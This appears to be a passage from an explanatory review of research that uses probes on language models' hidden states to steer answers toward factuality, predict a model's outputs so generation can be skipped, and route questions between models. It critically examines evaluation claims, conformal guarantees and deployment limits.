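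new h = h + g(h)

For questions the model had got wrong, the researchers trained g using a target: the model's hidden state after reading the question and the correct answer. The adjustment therefore pushes the model towards a state like the one it would have after reading a right answer. It applies only to the first step of writing, and the whole method added about 1.2% to the running time.

GPT-4o then compared answers with and without the adjustment. The adjusted models' win rate was 34.4% higher on average, which is reported in the abstract as answers being "34.4% more factual", but this isn't a gain in accuracy. The researchers had set aside exact-match marking because it missed partial improvements, such as a change from "2025" to "May" when the correct answer was May 2024. They also told GPT-4o to favour an answer that showed uncertainty if the other one was wrong. For example, when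 asked who played Angela's father in *Boy Meets World*, a model wrongly named William Daniels before the adjustment and replied "(Unknown)" after it, and GPT-4o chose the second answer.

The adjustment may therefore work partly by making the model refuse more often. This is plausible because Ferrando and colleagues showed that changing hidden states can turn answers into refusals. Replacing a false answer with "unknown" is useful, but a system could do that without changing the model's hidden states. Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, before and after the adjustment, would show how often it corrects wrong answers rather than replacing them with refusals.

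Alnuhait and colleagues checked for harm on 1,362 medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The system adjusted only nine right answers, and two of those got worse. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because 86% of the answers were wrong, which left only 185 right answers to damage. The nine false alarms were 5% of those. At that rate, the system would adjust about 39 right answers from a model that was right on 800 of 1,000 questions. The system also correctly flagged 672 wrong answers. The paper describes these as improved, but flagging an error doesn't show that the adjustment fixed it.

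The experiments used short answers to questions, so they don't show what the adjustment does to long replies, conversation or tone.

### Acting only when the forecast is reliable enough

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used a probe to decide when a model could skip its written reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B explain its reasoning before choosing a label, such as whether a film review was positive. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which label the model would choose. If the probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction without having the model generate any text.

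They set the threshold using labelled validation examples that were not used to train the probe. They chose the lowest threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions matched the model's eventual choice. Suppose 200 validation examples score above 0.7 and 170 of them match, while 120 score above 0.8 and 110 match. The match rates are 85% and 92%, so only 0.8 qualifies. If no threshold reaches 90%, the system never uses the probe.

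On 27 datasets, this reduced the number of computation steps by 65% on average. Accuracy rose slightly on average and fell by at most 1.4 points. The probe tended to be wrong on questions that the model itself was also likely to get wrong, so the probe's errors had little effect on accuracy.

Ashok and May say that the threshold gives a provable guarantee based on conformal prediction. In its standard form, conformal prediction uses a validation set to produce sets of possible labels that contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The proof requires the validation examples and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This holds if both are drawn at random from the same stream of questions, but fails if users start asking about new topics, the prompt changes, or someone updates the model.

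The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds:

- The standard proof covers an average over all cases, including those where the system doesn't act. Ashok and May's threshold uses only the match rate among confident predictions, so the proof doesn't directly cover it. If 90 of 100 confident predictions match in validation, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 82% to 95%.
- An average can hide a bad group. If 900 medical questions have a 95% match rate and 100 legal ones have 45%, the overall rate is still 90%.
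- The target is the model's own eventual choice. A prediction can match it perfectly and still be wrong.

Match rates fell below the 90% target in some tests. When the probe forecast whether the model would follow a required data format, the rate was 84% on one dataset. Ashok and May also trained the probe and set its threshold on datasets other than the one they tested it on. The system then saved more computation (81%) but lost 2.3 points of accuracy on average.

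The method worked better for refusals than for errors. The probe could forecast whether the model would refuse for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, and for 15% and 44% of two sets that included unanswerable questions, with more than 90% of those forecasts matching what the model did. But when Ashok and May trained probes to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, the results were close to chance. Ashok and May suggest that an error can't be predicted from a model's hidden states if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Lucky guesses may also have made the labels less reliable.

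### Limits in practice

Companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide its hidden states, so only they can probe it. Their customers can instead probe a different model. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) runs each question through the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applies a simple classifier to the resulting hidden state. These classifiers were competitive with more complex routers. They can't use information from inside the model that will answer, but Ashuach and colleagues found that such information adds little when a probe is given only the question.

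A probe also has to be retrained for each model. Alnuhait and colleagues applied a classifier trained on one model to another with hidden states of the same length, and its accuracy was 48% to 52%, no better than guessing. Two models can store the same information in different directions. Updating a model could cause a milder version of this problem, so the probe and its threshold need testing after every update.

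The kind of input also affects how well a probe predicts errors. *ReLope* (2026) studies systems that keep a small model's answer if a probe scores it above a threshold and otherwise send the question to a larger model. The probe's AUROC was 0.819 when the small model was given images and 0.853 when it was given captions instead, even though the model was more accurate with images (78.8% against 68.7%).

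Changes in the questions are harder to notice. On a new task, a probe can rank answers poorly, or still rank them well but need a new threshold, as in the earlier transfer tests. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort scored 0.850 on MATH when trained on MATH, but 0.540 when trained on GSM8K, although both sets are mathematics. To catch such changes, someone has to keep marking a random sample of recent answers, including those the probe did not flag. Checking only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not missed errors.

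No model developer seems to have said publicly that a deployed product uses a correctness probe to decide whether to show an answer. Companies don't always describe such systems, so this is weak evidence that none exist. vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, describes a system designed for production use that doesn't use hidden states. A text classifier first decides whether a prompt needs fact-checking. A detector then checks the answer's tokens against the supplied documents, which takes about 125 milliseconds for a text of 4,000 tokens. That is slower than a linear probe, but a detector that reads only text doesn't need retraining whenever the hidden states change.
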